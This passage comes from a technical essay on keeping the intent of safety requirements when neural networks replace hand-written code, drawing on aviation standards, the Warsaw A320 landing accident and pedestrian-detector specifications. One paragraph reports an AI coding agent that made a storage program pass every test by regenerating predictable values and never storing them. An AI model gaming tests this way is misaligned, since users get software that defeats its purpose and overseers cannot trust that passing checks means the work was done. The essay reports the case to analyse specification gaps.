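# Keeping the intent of safety requirements when a neural network replaces hand-written code

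## How safety requirements are broken down for hand-written software

A safety requirement is a statement of what a system must do, or must never do, so that it does not harm people. Engineers of aircraft, cars, railway signals and medical pumps begin with requirements for the whole machine, such as "the car shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing." Nobody can program that requirement directly, so engineers replace it with more detailed requirements on sensors, brakes and software, and replace those in turn, until a programmer can write each piece as code. They call this decomposition, or refinement. The intent of a requirement is what the people who set it want to be true in the world, including conditions they never wrote down.

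Developers now use neural networks, which learn from examples, for some jobs, especially identifying what is in a camera image. Nobody writes detailed requirements for the inside of a network, so the last steps of the breakdown disappear, along with the usual grounds for believing that the software satisfies the original requirement. How much that matters depends on what those steps achieve in hand-written software.

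### The 4+1 principles

Each industry has its own standard for safety-related software: DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars, EN 50128 for railways. They differ in vocabulary and in the techniques they recommend. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013), in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, argued that the same few principles lie beneath all of them. In outline, the developers of safety-related software must do the following:

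1. define software safety requirements that address what the software could contribute to hazards of the whole system;
2. maintain the intent of those requirements throughout decomposition;
3. show that the software satisfies the requirements;
4. identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that the design itself introduces.

Under the "+1", developers need confidence in each of the other four in proportion to the software's contribution to risk. A flight computer with no fallback therefore needs far more evidence than a protection system with an independent backup.

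Most of the principles guard against familiar kinds of failure. Principle 1 requires someone to ask at the start what the software could do wrong. For example, an infusion pump's software could read one keystroke as several and deliver 100 millilitres an hour instead of 10. A Boeing 777 that left Perth in 2005 illustrates principle 4. Its software had correctly stopped using a failed accelerometer, but after a restart it no longer treated the part as faulty and used its readings again when the backup failed too.

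Principle 2 is less obvious, because the intent can be lost between documents even when each one looks right. Hawkins and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of continuing validation. At each level, someone has to show that the detailed requirements are equivalent to the more abstract ones under all real-world conditions. Showing that the code satisfies the detailed requirements is not enough. In theory, engineers could avoid the problem by putting everything into the first high-level requirement, but in practice later design decisions call for details that nobody could have known beforehand.

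In the lecture slides *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Kelly adds that much of the intent stays unstated, sometimes deliberately, and that even the numbers can be missing. Kelly also extends the principle beyond requirements documents to testing. Turning a requirement into a test case also requires interpretation, and a passed test does not by itself show convincingly that the software meets the requirement.

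### When a refinement is correct

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave gave a precise rule for judging a single step. The rule first divides the world into the machine, which is the computer with its software, and the environment, which is the part of the world the machine has to affect. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, such as the aircraft slowing down or the pedestrian being unhurt. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment.

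Something has to bridge the two, and that is a set of assumptions about how the environment behaves. In "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", also from 1997, Zave and Jackson put the pieces together. Write S for the specification, K for the assumptions about the environment and R for the requirement. The refinement is correct when

S and K together imply R.

Whenever the machine meets its specification S and the assumptions K hold, the requirement R must hold as well. Software that implements S perfectly can therefore still be unsafe, because R can fail if K is false. Testing the software against S will not reveal that K is false, because K is not a statement about the software.

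Real projects refine requirements in several steps, and the assumptions accumulate. Suppose low-level requirements L imply high-level requirements H given assumptions K₁, and H implies the system requirement R given assumptions K₂. Then L is guaranteed to imply R only if K₁ and K₂ both hold. The final guarantee depends on every assumption engineers made at any step, including those they didn't record.

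### From high-level requirements to code in DO-178C

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main guidance that makers of airborne software follow to get regulatory approval. The work begins under a companion document, ARP 4754A, with a system safety assessment that allocates safety requirements to the software and assigns it a level, with A the most critical. Analysts writing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reconstructed the safety argument implicit in DO-178C and observed that it depends heavily on this separate process and the system requirements it produces.

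Within the software project, requirements have two main levels. High-level requirements state *what* the software must achieve. In *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, an interview by Wong, Romanski describes them as the intended behaviour at the software's boundary with the rest of the system. Low-level requirements state *how* the software must achieve this, in enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them. Banks and Ashmore (2019) note in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* that low-level requirements often contain pseudo-code or formulas because ordinary prose leaves too much room for interpretation.

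Reviewers then check the low-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore summarize this check as establishing seven things: that the requirements comply with the high-level ones, are accurate and consistent, suit the computer that will run the software, can be verified, conform to the project's standards, are traceable, and contain correct algorithms.

Traceability means a recorded and justified link from each detailed requirement or test back to the requirement it serves. LDRA, a vendor of software testing tools, quotes two purposes for the links between low-level requirements and source code. Engineers trace from requirements to code to confirm that the code implements every low-level requirement, and from code to requirements to confirm that no code performs an undocumented function. How far the links must reach depends on how critical the software is. At level D, developers may treat the software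 as a black box, tracing system requirements to high-level requirements and then to tests, with no trace to the code. From level C upwards, they also test against the low-level requirements and measure whether those tests have exercised every statement.

Design work sometimes produces a requirement with no parent, because one of the software team's choices creates a new way to fail. Under DO-178C, the team passes these "derived" requirements back to the system safety assessment, where someone judges their effect.

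These practices make it hard to lose a requirement, but they protect less well against misreading one. Hawkins and colleagues found that the standards demand traces everywhere but put little emphasis on the reasons behind them. A link can therefore record that requirement 14.2 comes from requirement 14 without any argument that 14.2 is enough. Kelly lists the belief that traceability data is sufficient as a pitfall, and recommends "rich traceability", in which engineers also write down why they think the decomposition holds. In the refinement rule, those reasons mostly belong to K, the assumptions about the world. A reviewer needs these assumptions to check a low-level requirement against a high-level one, and must work them out unaided if nobody has written them down.

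### Thrust reversers only on the ground

An example from aviation illustrates these assumptions. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. Ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wing, reduce lift so that the wheels carry more of the aircraft's weight and brake more effectively. Deploying either in flight can be catastrophic. The FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER*, an account of the loss of a Lauda Air jet, describes how reversed exhaust could flow over the top of the wing at high speed and high power. Earlier flight tests had covered only low speed with idling engines, so this danger went undiscovered until the accident.

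*The importance of intent* (Ashmore, 2019) gives the requirement that thrust reversers should only be available while the aircraft is on the ground. A programmer cannot code "on the ground" directly, because the computer has access only to sensor readings, not to the fact itself.

A first attempt uses a weight-on-wheels switch on each main landing-gear strut. Each switch closes when its strut takes load, and the software declares "on ground" if both switches are closed. But the people who set the requirement also meant it to hold when equipment fails, and with one damaged switch the pilots could not use the reversers on any landing. So the engineers also let the software declare "on ground" when only one switch is closed, if the wheel on that strut is turning faster than some threshold.

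The last complication Ashmore describes before writing "And so on" is the weather. In a crosswind, a pilot may land with one wing low, which puts the weight on a single strut, so the two-switch condition fails. The wheel-speed alternative should cover this case, but in heavy rain a tyre can aquaplane, riding on a film of water without spinning up. In a crosswind with standing water, both conditions fail even though the aircraft is on the runway.

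The refinement rule helps identify what went wrong. Let G mean that the aircraft is on the ground, C that the software's condition is true, and D that the reversers can deploy. The specification makes D true exactly when C is. The written requirement, that the reversers can deploy *only* on the ground, means that D implies G, and it holds as long as C is never true in the air. All of Ashmore's awkward cases satisfy this requirement but violate an unwritten one, that G should imply D, so that pilots can deploy the reversers whenever the aircraft is on the ground. Meeting that requirement needs the converse assumption, that the sensors register the aircraft as on the ground whenever it is.

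The two halves are in tension because each "or" that engineers add to make the reversers available in more kinds of landing also gives the software another way to allow them in flight by mistake. For instance, wheels keep spinning for a while after take-off, so a switch stuck closed could satisfy the wheel-speed alternative just after the aircraft leaves the runway. To choose sensibly, engineers need to know how bad each error is, and the one-sentence requirement doesn't include that.

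### The Warsaw accident

This combination of circumstances occurred on 14 September 1993, when Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A training captain, who was in the co-pilot's seat, and one passenger died.

Hawkins and colleagues use the accident to explain principle 2, and textbooks and lectures repeat it in several versions. The best source is the Polish investigators' report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), which gives the exact conditions. Once selected, the ground spoilers would extend if the shock absorbers on *both* main landing gears had compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms each, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers would deploy only if both shock absorbers had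 compressed. The crew could not override either condition.

Air traffic control had warned the pilots of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and they had added about 20 knots to their approach speed. They landed with the right wing low to counter the crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres beyond the start of the runway, and the left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds, the spoilers and reversers did not move because one shock absorber had not compressed and the wheels were aquaplaning. The pilot tried the wheel brakes at once, but they began to work only about four seconds after the left gear touched down. By then less than 1,275 metres of wet runway remained, and the aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots.

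Some retellings contain errors. Hawkins and colleagues give the threshold as 12 tons on each gear, but that is roughly the figure for both gears together. They also write that braking "was not activated", when it was only late. The Polish report is inconsistent about the wheel brakes, tying them to the 72-knot speed in its narrative and to a different reference speed in its description of the system.

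The software still did what its specification required, but an engineering analysis suggests that one low wing was not the only reason the specification's assumption failed. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) estimated that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying about 49.5 of the aircraft's nearly 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both shock absorbers took 12.6. Leyman calculated that even with the wings level, the spoilers would have been delayed by about four seconds. Weight on the wheels is a good indication that an aircraft is on the ground at normal landing speeds, but not when it lands fast.

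The logic is a clear case of lost intent, but it does not fully explain the crash. The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the pilots continued a fast, long landing in an excessive tailwind when they could still have gone around. They listed the aircraft's design as a further influence on what the crew could do. Leyman, who had been responsible for A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, calculated how changing single factors would have affected the stopping distance. If one main gear and the nose gear had been enough to trigger braking, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,510 to 2,745 metres, depending on whether the calculation also leaves out aquaplaning. The runway was about 2,800 metres long. The aircraft would also have stopped in 2,225 metres at the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's own manual, and in about 2,350 metres without aquaplaning.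 Leyman thought it unprofitable to single out one cause, and the figures support his view.

The repair also matters for the comparison with neural networks, because engineers could find the faulty condition and change it. The design documents stated it in a line anyone could read, which required *both* shock absorbers to be compressed. After a review of the air-to-ground sensing logic, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320-111, -211, and -231 Airplanes* (1994) required airlines to fit two-stage shock absorbers, which let the aircraft register the ground sooner. The French aviation authority DGAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996) made a new function mandatory for landings in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways. With this function, the spoilers rise part of the way when only *one* main gear has compressed. The FAA's *Airworthiness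 Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1998) set the same requirement for American operators. The change involved rewiring at three computer connectors. The FAA estimated that this would take 17 hours and cost $1,020 per aircraft, all for labour, since the manufacturer supplied the parts free.

None of these directives mentions Warsaw, and the service bulletin for the shock absorbers came out three months before the accident. The French order came almost three years after the crash. Still, each change had a definite place in the logic, and engineers could work out its effect in advance. Airbus' *Safety First* (2010) lists the later spoiler conditions in a few lines, then describes another revision, made because spoilers had failed to extend when pilots left a lever in the wrong position. The new version also lets the spoilers extend partly at touchdown to limit bouncing.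 Before releasing it, Airbus simulated a dozen hard landings with and without this partial extension, which reduced the average load at the second impact from about 3.2 g to 1.7 g.

### What a trained network replaces

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Instead of choosing the weights by hand, developers collect examples of the inputs the network will receive, such as photographs of streets. People or other software label each example with the answer the network should give, such as whether a pedestrian is present. A training program then runs the examples through the network and compares its outputs with the labels.

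The comparison uses a formula, the loss function, which turns each mismatch into a number. In a common version, the loss for an image that contains a pedestrian is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to "pedestrian". An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss over the examples, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then measure performance on a test set, which is a set of examples they kept out of training, because a network can do well on images it has already processed and badly on new ones. The trained network is called the ML model, and the model together with the processing before and after it is called the ML component.

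Much of the DO-178C process stays the same when a neural network replaces hand-written code. Engineers still write the system requirement, and they can write a high-level requirement for the component. The training program is ordinary software, so, as Banks and Ashmore point out, developers can write its high-level and low-level requirements in the normal way. But the step from the component's high-level requirement through low-level requirements to code is missing. The network's weights replace the code, and they are not derived from a written specification, though Banks and Ashmore suggest treating the training data as an abstract form of one. They judge that current practice could satisfy principles 1 and 4+1 for such software, but that principles 2, 3 and 4 were all compromised to some degree.

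Their example is similar to the thrust reverser. A drone has to detect that it has landed on rough ground, where weight-on-wheels switches are no use, so a network uses its accelerations, height and airspeed to classify it as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. Suppose that network reported "in the air" for nine seconds on a wet strip. The engineers would find no line of code to correct, like the one containing "both" in the thrust reverser's logic. They could gather data from more wet landings and retrain the network, but they would then have to test whether the new weights had fixed the fault and whether they had caused another. Developers often accept this drawback because they cannot write down the function they want, a difficulty known as the semantic gap.

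Developers usually have error counts instead of a readable condition. For a network that detects pedestrians, a false negative is a pedestrian it misses, and a false positive is a detection where there is no pedestrian. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that it detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real pedestrians. If a test set contains 100 pedestrians and the network makes 120 detections, 90 of them correct, there are 10 false negatives and 30 false positives. Its recall is 90 per cent and its precision is 75 per cent.

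The network gives each possible detection a score, and developers can trade missed pedestrians against false alarms by choosing the threshold above which a detection counts. A lower threshold generally catches more pedestrians but makes the car brake unnecessarily more often. The A320's designers faced the same choice when they required weight on both shock absorbers. They set this strict condition to avoid falsely detecting a landing during flight, but at Warsaw it produced a false negative after the plane had touched down.

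Such percentages mean little without the conditions in which they hold. Engineers of automated vehicles therefore define an operational design domain (ODD): the road types, weather, light and other conditions in which they design the system to work. In the refinement rule, the assumptions K have to be true throughout the ODD, and a test set is evidence about the requirement only to the extent that it represents the ODD. Someone also has to notice when the vehicle has left the ODD. The A320 had a tailwind limit of 10 knots. The pilots had the wind on their displays throughout the approach but continued the landing, and the flight recorder showed a tailwind of 18 knots at touchdown.

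## Why some tasks cannot be fully specified

Engineers could write down the landing logic that failed at Warsaw, but nobody has written a comparable rule for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. Developers train networks for such tasks because they can collect many correct answers but cannot state the rule that produces them. This makes it hard to follow the second of the 4+1 principles, which requires developers to maintain the intent of a requirement as they break it down into more detailed ones. If they cannot state the detailed requirement, a reviewer has nothing to compare with the original.

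### The semantic gap and its causes

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the semantic gap as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have explicitly specified. The gap arises when their intentions, which are often implicit and ambiguous, are more varied than the specification. The landing condition for the thrust reversers left a small gap of this kind. Burton and colleagues accept that every complex system has a semantic gap to some extent, but argue that three factors make it far worse in autonomous systems.

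One reason some tasks cannot be fully specified is their environment. A city street contains people and vehicles of many shapes and speeds, and nobody can list all the situations they might create. Any list would also go out of date, because new kinds of vehicle appear and people change how they behave around automated cars.

The system itself is another reason some tasks cannot be fully specified. Each type of sensor has its own weaknesses, so designers combine several and then need software to reconcile them. The more complicated this software becomes, the harder it is to predict what the car will do, and therefore to know which of the car's limitations the specification must allow for.

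Finally, people hand decisions over to the system. A driver might cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle in the lane, although traffic law forbids this. Other drivers expect it, and a car that kept to the rule might be hit from behind. Nobody had to specify this exception while a person was driving. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of a drive from York to London, for which a human driver needs only the destination and works out the rest. When a computer drives, its developers have to provide for the decisions the driver used to make.

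The same gap appears in medicine. Burton and colleagues describe AI Clinician, an experimental system that advises on treating sepsis with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. To turn the goal of curing the patient into a problem a computer could solve, its developers used 48 recorded variables to assign each patient to one of 750 states. The system recommends whatever treatment is likely to move the patient to a state with a higher score. But patients also lose fluid in ways that no electronic record captures. The system might therefore follow its specification but go against its developers' intent, by recommending more fluid when a doctor at the bedside could see that the patient was already waterlogged.

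Developers mostly narrow the gap by limiting what the system has to do. They restrict automated driving to certain stretches of motorway in good weather, forbid overtaking, or keep the car within a part of a city they have mapped in detail. They may also keep a safety driver on board to make some of the decisions. Burton and colleagues point out that all these measures give up part of the intended function.

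### Why intentions stay unwritten

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that engineers generally cannot close the gap by working harder on the requirements, at least for systems that operate in an open and changing world. They distinguish a requirement gap, between what people want and what they wrote down, from a model gap, between the real world and the assumptions used to check the software. In the refinement rule from the previous section, the model gap corresponds to false assumptions K. Even a correct proof that S and K imply R does not close either gap.

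The main example is a program that stores values and returns them on request. An AI coding agent, told to make it faster, produced a version that ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test. The test data were predictable, so the new program regenerated the values when asked and never stored them. Nobody had thought to write down the requirement that the program store the values users give it.

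Krentsel and colleagues give several reasons why people leave such things out. People can often judge a particular behaviour more easily than they can state the general rule. They also discover what they want by watching a system work. For instance, a company's software may have to pay out its first four-figure refund before the company realises that it wants a person to approve large ones. Nobody can judge every possible behaviour in advance, because that would require a complete description of the world.

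An alternative is to record many human judgements and train a model to imitate them. Krentsel and colleagues object that such a model could agree with every recorded judgement and still differ from people on a new case. They are writing about software development in general, but a pedestrian detector trained on labelled photographs is this kind of model.

Some of what a specification omits is written down elsewhere. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements as scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and experts' heads. It proposes using large AI models to draft candidate specifications from this material for engineers to check. This might recover conditions that somebody once wrote down, but it helps less with those that people notice only when a system violates them.

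### Trying to define a pedestrian

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) use the word "pedestrian" to illustrate the difficulty of specifying a task fully. A complete definition would need a condition that is necessary, meaning every pedestrian meets it, and sufficient, meaning only pedestrians meet it.

Salay and Czarnecki's candidate for a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian is having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and upright. The condition is not necessary, because it excludes a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind a sign. It is not strictly sufficient either, because a shop mannequin meets it. They suggest adding a rule that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window, but a mannequin can also stand on the pavement.

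Salay and Czarnecki propose, as a necessary condition, that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. This is nearly always true, but a tall parent carrying a child on their shoulders could violate it. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that both of their conditions hold with high likelihood.

Each clause that engineers add to the definition of "pedestrian", whether for wheelchairs, mannequins or children on shoulders, uses words that are as hard to define as "pedestrian". A camera gives the computer brightness values for each pixel, and no simple test on those values identifies a leg or a torso. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. A definition in formal logic can look exact because it has symbols for "leg" and "connected", but still be impossible to check against an image. The thrust-reverser logic did not have this problem, because its refinement ended in sensor readings.

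Describing the body in a form closer to the image partly solves this problem. A deformable part model, for example, represents a person as a set of movable parts in typical positions, and a program can measure how well an image fits the model. People can understand and examine such a model, but developers still have to train it partly from examples.

People do not always apply their own categories consistently. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81 per cent of their second labels matched their first. Categories of web page are probably vaguer than "pedestrian", so the figure should not be applied to street scenes. But street scenes also have borderline cases, such as someone pushing a bicycle or climbing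 out of a parked car. How to label them depends on the purpose of the label, not on a dictionary definition. If the purpose is to avoid hitting people, both should count as pedestrians.

### Using machine learning only where it is needed

Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software part of the car standard ISO 26262 and proposed adding a decision gate before any training begins. For each safety requirement, developers would have to assess whether they need machine learning. If a programmed component would perform acceptably, they would have to program it.

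The requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" qualifies for a trained component because nobody can specify it completely. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" does not qualify, because an obstacle is something solid that takes up space, which radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) can detect without identifying the object. If one component does both jobs, Salay and Czarnecki recommend splitting it, so that developers program the obstacle detector and train only the pedestrian detector.

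Developers can sometimes replace a requirement they cannot fully specify with a stronger one that they can. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that detects all obstacles detects all pedestrians. If the car only has to avoid collisions, the stronger requirement is enough. Salay and Czarnecki describe an arrangement called a safety envelope, in which the programmed obstacle detector alone is responsible for safety. The neural network runs beside it and can improve the driving only within the limits the detector sets.

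This restores the ordinary chain of requirements, but it has the same weakness as the thrust-reverser logic. "The car shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing" comes with an unwritten requirement that the car should not stop for no reason. A car that brakes for every drifting plastic bag meets the written requirement but violates the unwritten one, and may be hit from behind. Salay and Czarnecki therefore allow the stronger requirement only where the car still works acceptably with it.

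The stronger requirement also discards information that matters for safety. Salay and Czarnecki mention the rare case in which a car must hit one of two obstacles and must identify which is the person. They also give a more ordinary reason to identify people, which is that pedestrians move unpredictably. A car should pass a person at the kerb more cautiously than a post, but an obstacle detector cannot distinguish them. So even after developers have programmed everything they can, the network must still meet part of the safety requirement.

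### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications for the rest, and describe several kinds. A complete specification fixes exactly one output for every permitted input, while a partial one only rules out some outputs. Its advantage over a training set is that it applies to every possible image, including those nobody has collected.

| Kind of constraint | Example for a pedestrian detector |
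|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | An upright object with a head, torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian |
| Necessary condition | A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall |
| Invariant | Shifting the picture one pixel to the right does not change the answer |
| Statistical constraint | The heights of pedestrians fit a known distribution |
| Constraint from context | A pedestrian is within a set distance of the road and not in a shop window |

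Invariants are especially useful because they avoid the grounding problem. Write F(I) for the detector's answer to image I, and g for a change to the image, such as shifting it or adding snow. The detector is invariant to g if

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I.

Engineers can check this on any image by comparing two answers, without defining a pedestrian or even knowing whether the image contains one.

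Developers can use such constraints to generate extra training images by adding snow to existing ones, to penalise violations in the loss function, or to check the network's outputs while the car is driving. They can also put a program in front of the network to decide the cases that the partial specification settles and pass the rest to the network. In another design, the program is a cautious fallback that treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian when the network has low confidence in its answer.

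Still, partial specifications can be very weak. A detector that always answers "no pedestrian" satisfies every invariant, and it satisfies the height limit and the rule about shop windows because these restrict only what it may call a pedestrian. Of these constraints, only the sufficient condition rules it out, and the grounding problem affects that condition most. Salay and Czarnecki ask developers to write the strongest partial specification they can, together with requirements on the data, but even that specification may not be strong enough. Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider partial specification viable but acknowledge that it is hard to define when one is sufficient. They expect monitoring during operation to cover some of what is missing.

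### Human vision as the standard

An invariant such as "snow does not change the answer" also needs a limit on the amount of snow, because nobody could see a pedestrian in a heavy enough blizzard. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) uses experiments with people to set that limit. A change to an image that does not affect people's judgement should not affect the network's either.

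Hu and colleagues first built a scale for the size of a change to a picture, using an existing measure of image quality that tracks human opinion closely. The scale starts at 0, for changes that people cannot see or that improve the picture, and approaches 1 as the picture loses its visual information. Image-editor settings would not work as a scale, because raising the brightness makes objects easier to see in a dark picture but harder to see in a pale one.

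They then used a checklist of hazards in computer vision to choose eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, brightness and noise. About 2,000 people recruited online saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose between "car" and "not car". Each kind of change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged each picture, giving 80,000 judgements in all. The limit for each change was the point where people's performance became significantly worse. Their accuracy held up to 0.84 on the scale for frost, but only to 0.48 for random changes of colour.

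These limits give two requirements that a computer can check. Within the range of changes that people tolerate, the network's accuracy must be no lower than on the original pictures. The network must also give the same answers for the original and changed pictures as often as it does when the change is minimal. The second requirement needs no labels, and checking it can reveal faults that measuring accuracy would miss. On heavily compressed pictures, one network ranked second of seven for preserving accuracy but last for keeping its answers the same.

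None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but the test is stricter for networks than for people. The limit for people is the point at which a decline becomes statistically clear, whereas a network passes only if there is 95 per cent confidence that its accuracy has not declined at all. A network whose accuracy truly stayed the same would usually fail. The sizes of the declines are more informative than the failures. With frost, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell only from 99.6 to 99.1 per cent. With changes of contrast, the accuracy of another network, tested on very small pictures, fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent.

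The method makes a vague expectation measurable, but it covers only a small part of what a driver does by sight. The participants had one question to answer, about cars, and saw still pictures, so the experiment did not cover changes over time. The eight image changes affect the whole picture and do not include an unusual posture or a body half hidden behind a van. The limits also apply only to similar pictures. For frost, the limit was 0.61 on very small pictures instead of 0.84.

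Hu and colleagues' accuracy requirement compares a network's performance on altered pictures with its performance on the originals. In one of their illustrations, a network meets the requirement by recognising one of three original pictures and a third of the altered ones. The method can therefore show that frost does not make a detector worse, but not that the detector was good enough in the first place. It also sets no requirement for conditions in which people cannot see, such as thick fog, even though the car must still avoid pedestrians then.

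### A network with a complete specification

All these difficulties arise when a neural network performs a task that lacks a complete specification. A case from aviation helps to separate the effects of the network from those of the missing specification, because there the specification is complete. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending collision and advise them how to avoid it. Its designers used a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft to calculate in advance a table that scores each possible manoeuvre in each situation. The system recommends the manoeuvre with the highest score.

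The table is too big for the onboard computers. Even after engineers reduced the table for horizontal manoeuvres by a factor of about 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can store an approximation of the table in far less space, but it will sometimes give the wrong advice.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied a remedy on two simplified, openly available versions of the system. They trained small networks to reproduce the table and ran them on every situation in it, about 2.2 million for horizontal manoeuvres and 36 million for vertical ones. Wherever a network's advice differed from the table's, they stored the table's advice in a separate list. In operation, the software checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation is not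 there. The combination of network and list is called a Safety Net.

The networks gave the right advice in 99.65 per cent of horizontal situations and 97.77 per cent of vertical ones. The lists corrected the rest, roughly 7,500 horizontal and 810,000 vertical situations. The complete horizontal and vertical systems took up 4.8 and 223 megabytes, which would fit on existing hardware. Christensen and colleagues deliberately tested the networks on their training data. The table contained every case in the specification, so the networks did not have to handle new ones.

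The guarantee is exact but narrow. When real aircraft are at distances and angles between those in the table, the software uses the advice for the nearest listed situation. The original system blended the scores of neighbouring entries, so the two systems could disagree between the points that Christensen and colleagues checked. Their horizontal version also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. They estimate that the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion situations for each of its parts, compared with 53,792 in theirs. Their check also does not establish that the table's advice is good, because that depends on the model of encounters on which the table is based, and that model makes its own assumptions.

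Engineers could not do the same for a pedestrian detector. The number of possible colour pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels is larger than a 1 followed by 7,000 zeros. Even if a computer could go through them all, somebody would still have to supply the right answer for each one.

### What the network adds to the difficulty

Salay and Czarnecki roughly estimated how much of the difficulty comes from lacking a specification and how much from not understanding the software. They took the methods that ISO 26262 recommends for verification, such as inspecting the code, and for testing, and counted how many would still work under different conditions, giving highly recommended methods double weight. If engineers can understand the software but have no specification, 50 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods remain. If they have a specification but cannot understand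 the software, only 26 per cent of the verification methods remain, but 97 per cent of the testing methods do. The count depends on their own judgement of which methods apply, and it does not measure how many faults each would find. But it is consistent with the Safety Nets result, where nobody needed to understand the networks because the table provided the right answer for every test.

The storage program, by contrast, was ordinary code that passed every test but still defeated its purpose because a requirement was missing. Together, these cases suggest that the intent of a requirement gets lost mainly because the specification is missing. Replacing the network with hand-written code would not recover that intent, even if somebody could write code that recognises pedestrians.

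The network also adds problems of its own. Burton and colleagues describe how a network might give an object an 83 per cent probability of being a pedestrian, then give it only 26 per cent in the next frame and 67 per cent for a road sign, even though a person would see no difference between the frames. People can tell that this is wrong without a definition of "pedestrian", but engineers have no line of code to correct. Burton and colleagues compare the situation to having "no free lunch". Machine learning spares engineers the work of writing the specification, but they then have to show that what the network learned matches what people intended.

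Using a network also makes it easier to skip asking what people intended. Whoever programmed the A320's landing logic had to know whether one compressed shock absorber was enough or both were necessary, which could have prompted someone to ask what should happen in a crosswind. Developers can train a pedestrian detector without deciding whether a person pushing a bicycle counts. The people who label the pictures then decide it one picture at a time, perhaps inconsistently, and without documenting the choice. Developers can avoid this part of the problem by writing even a weak partial specification before training, because somebody would then have to answer such questions and write the answers down.

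## From a permitted failure rate to an error rate per image

Developers usually limit how often a network may be wrong when nobody can specify the right answer for every image. For that limit to serve a safety requirement, someone must derive it from that requirement. Aviation engineers already state how often a dangerous hardware failure may happen, but their rules for software contain no such numbers.

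### Failure rates for hardware, rigour for software

A quantitative safety objective is the highest acceptable average probability of a harmful event, per flight, hour or operation, and it is lower for more severe events. A failure with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an illustrative assessment of an aircraft that lands itself. It allows a wrong pitch angle at most once in a billion approaches, because the error could be catastrophic. It allows the camera system to miss the runway once in 10,000, because the camera is one of several sources of guidance.

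Engineers use a fault tree to divide an objective among the parts of a system. This diagram works backwards from the harmful event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers assign a probability to each hardware failure in the tree, but recommended practice leaves software errors out. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that guidelines such as DO-178C deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead call for a more rigorous development process when an error would have worse effects. The reasoning is that a worn part fails at an unpredictable moment, whereas a programming error gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur.

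A trained network resembles software in this respect. If it no longer learns in use, the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, nevertheless gives it a failure probability:

P(wrong answer) = the sum of Pr(x) over every input x that the network gets wrong.

Here Pr(x) is the probability that input x occurs in operation. All the randomness in this definition comes from the scenes in front of the camera, not from the network. This makes the definition legitimate, but it also means that errors will cluster wherever difficult images do.

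Pai expects regulators to require both a level of rigour and a failure probability for components that contain networks, but notes that current guidance does not explain how to turn the probability into a performance requirement. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) still say that existing certification standards may be inadequate for machine learning.

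### A detector for "No Entry" signs

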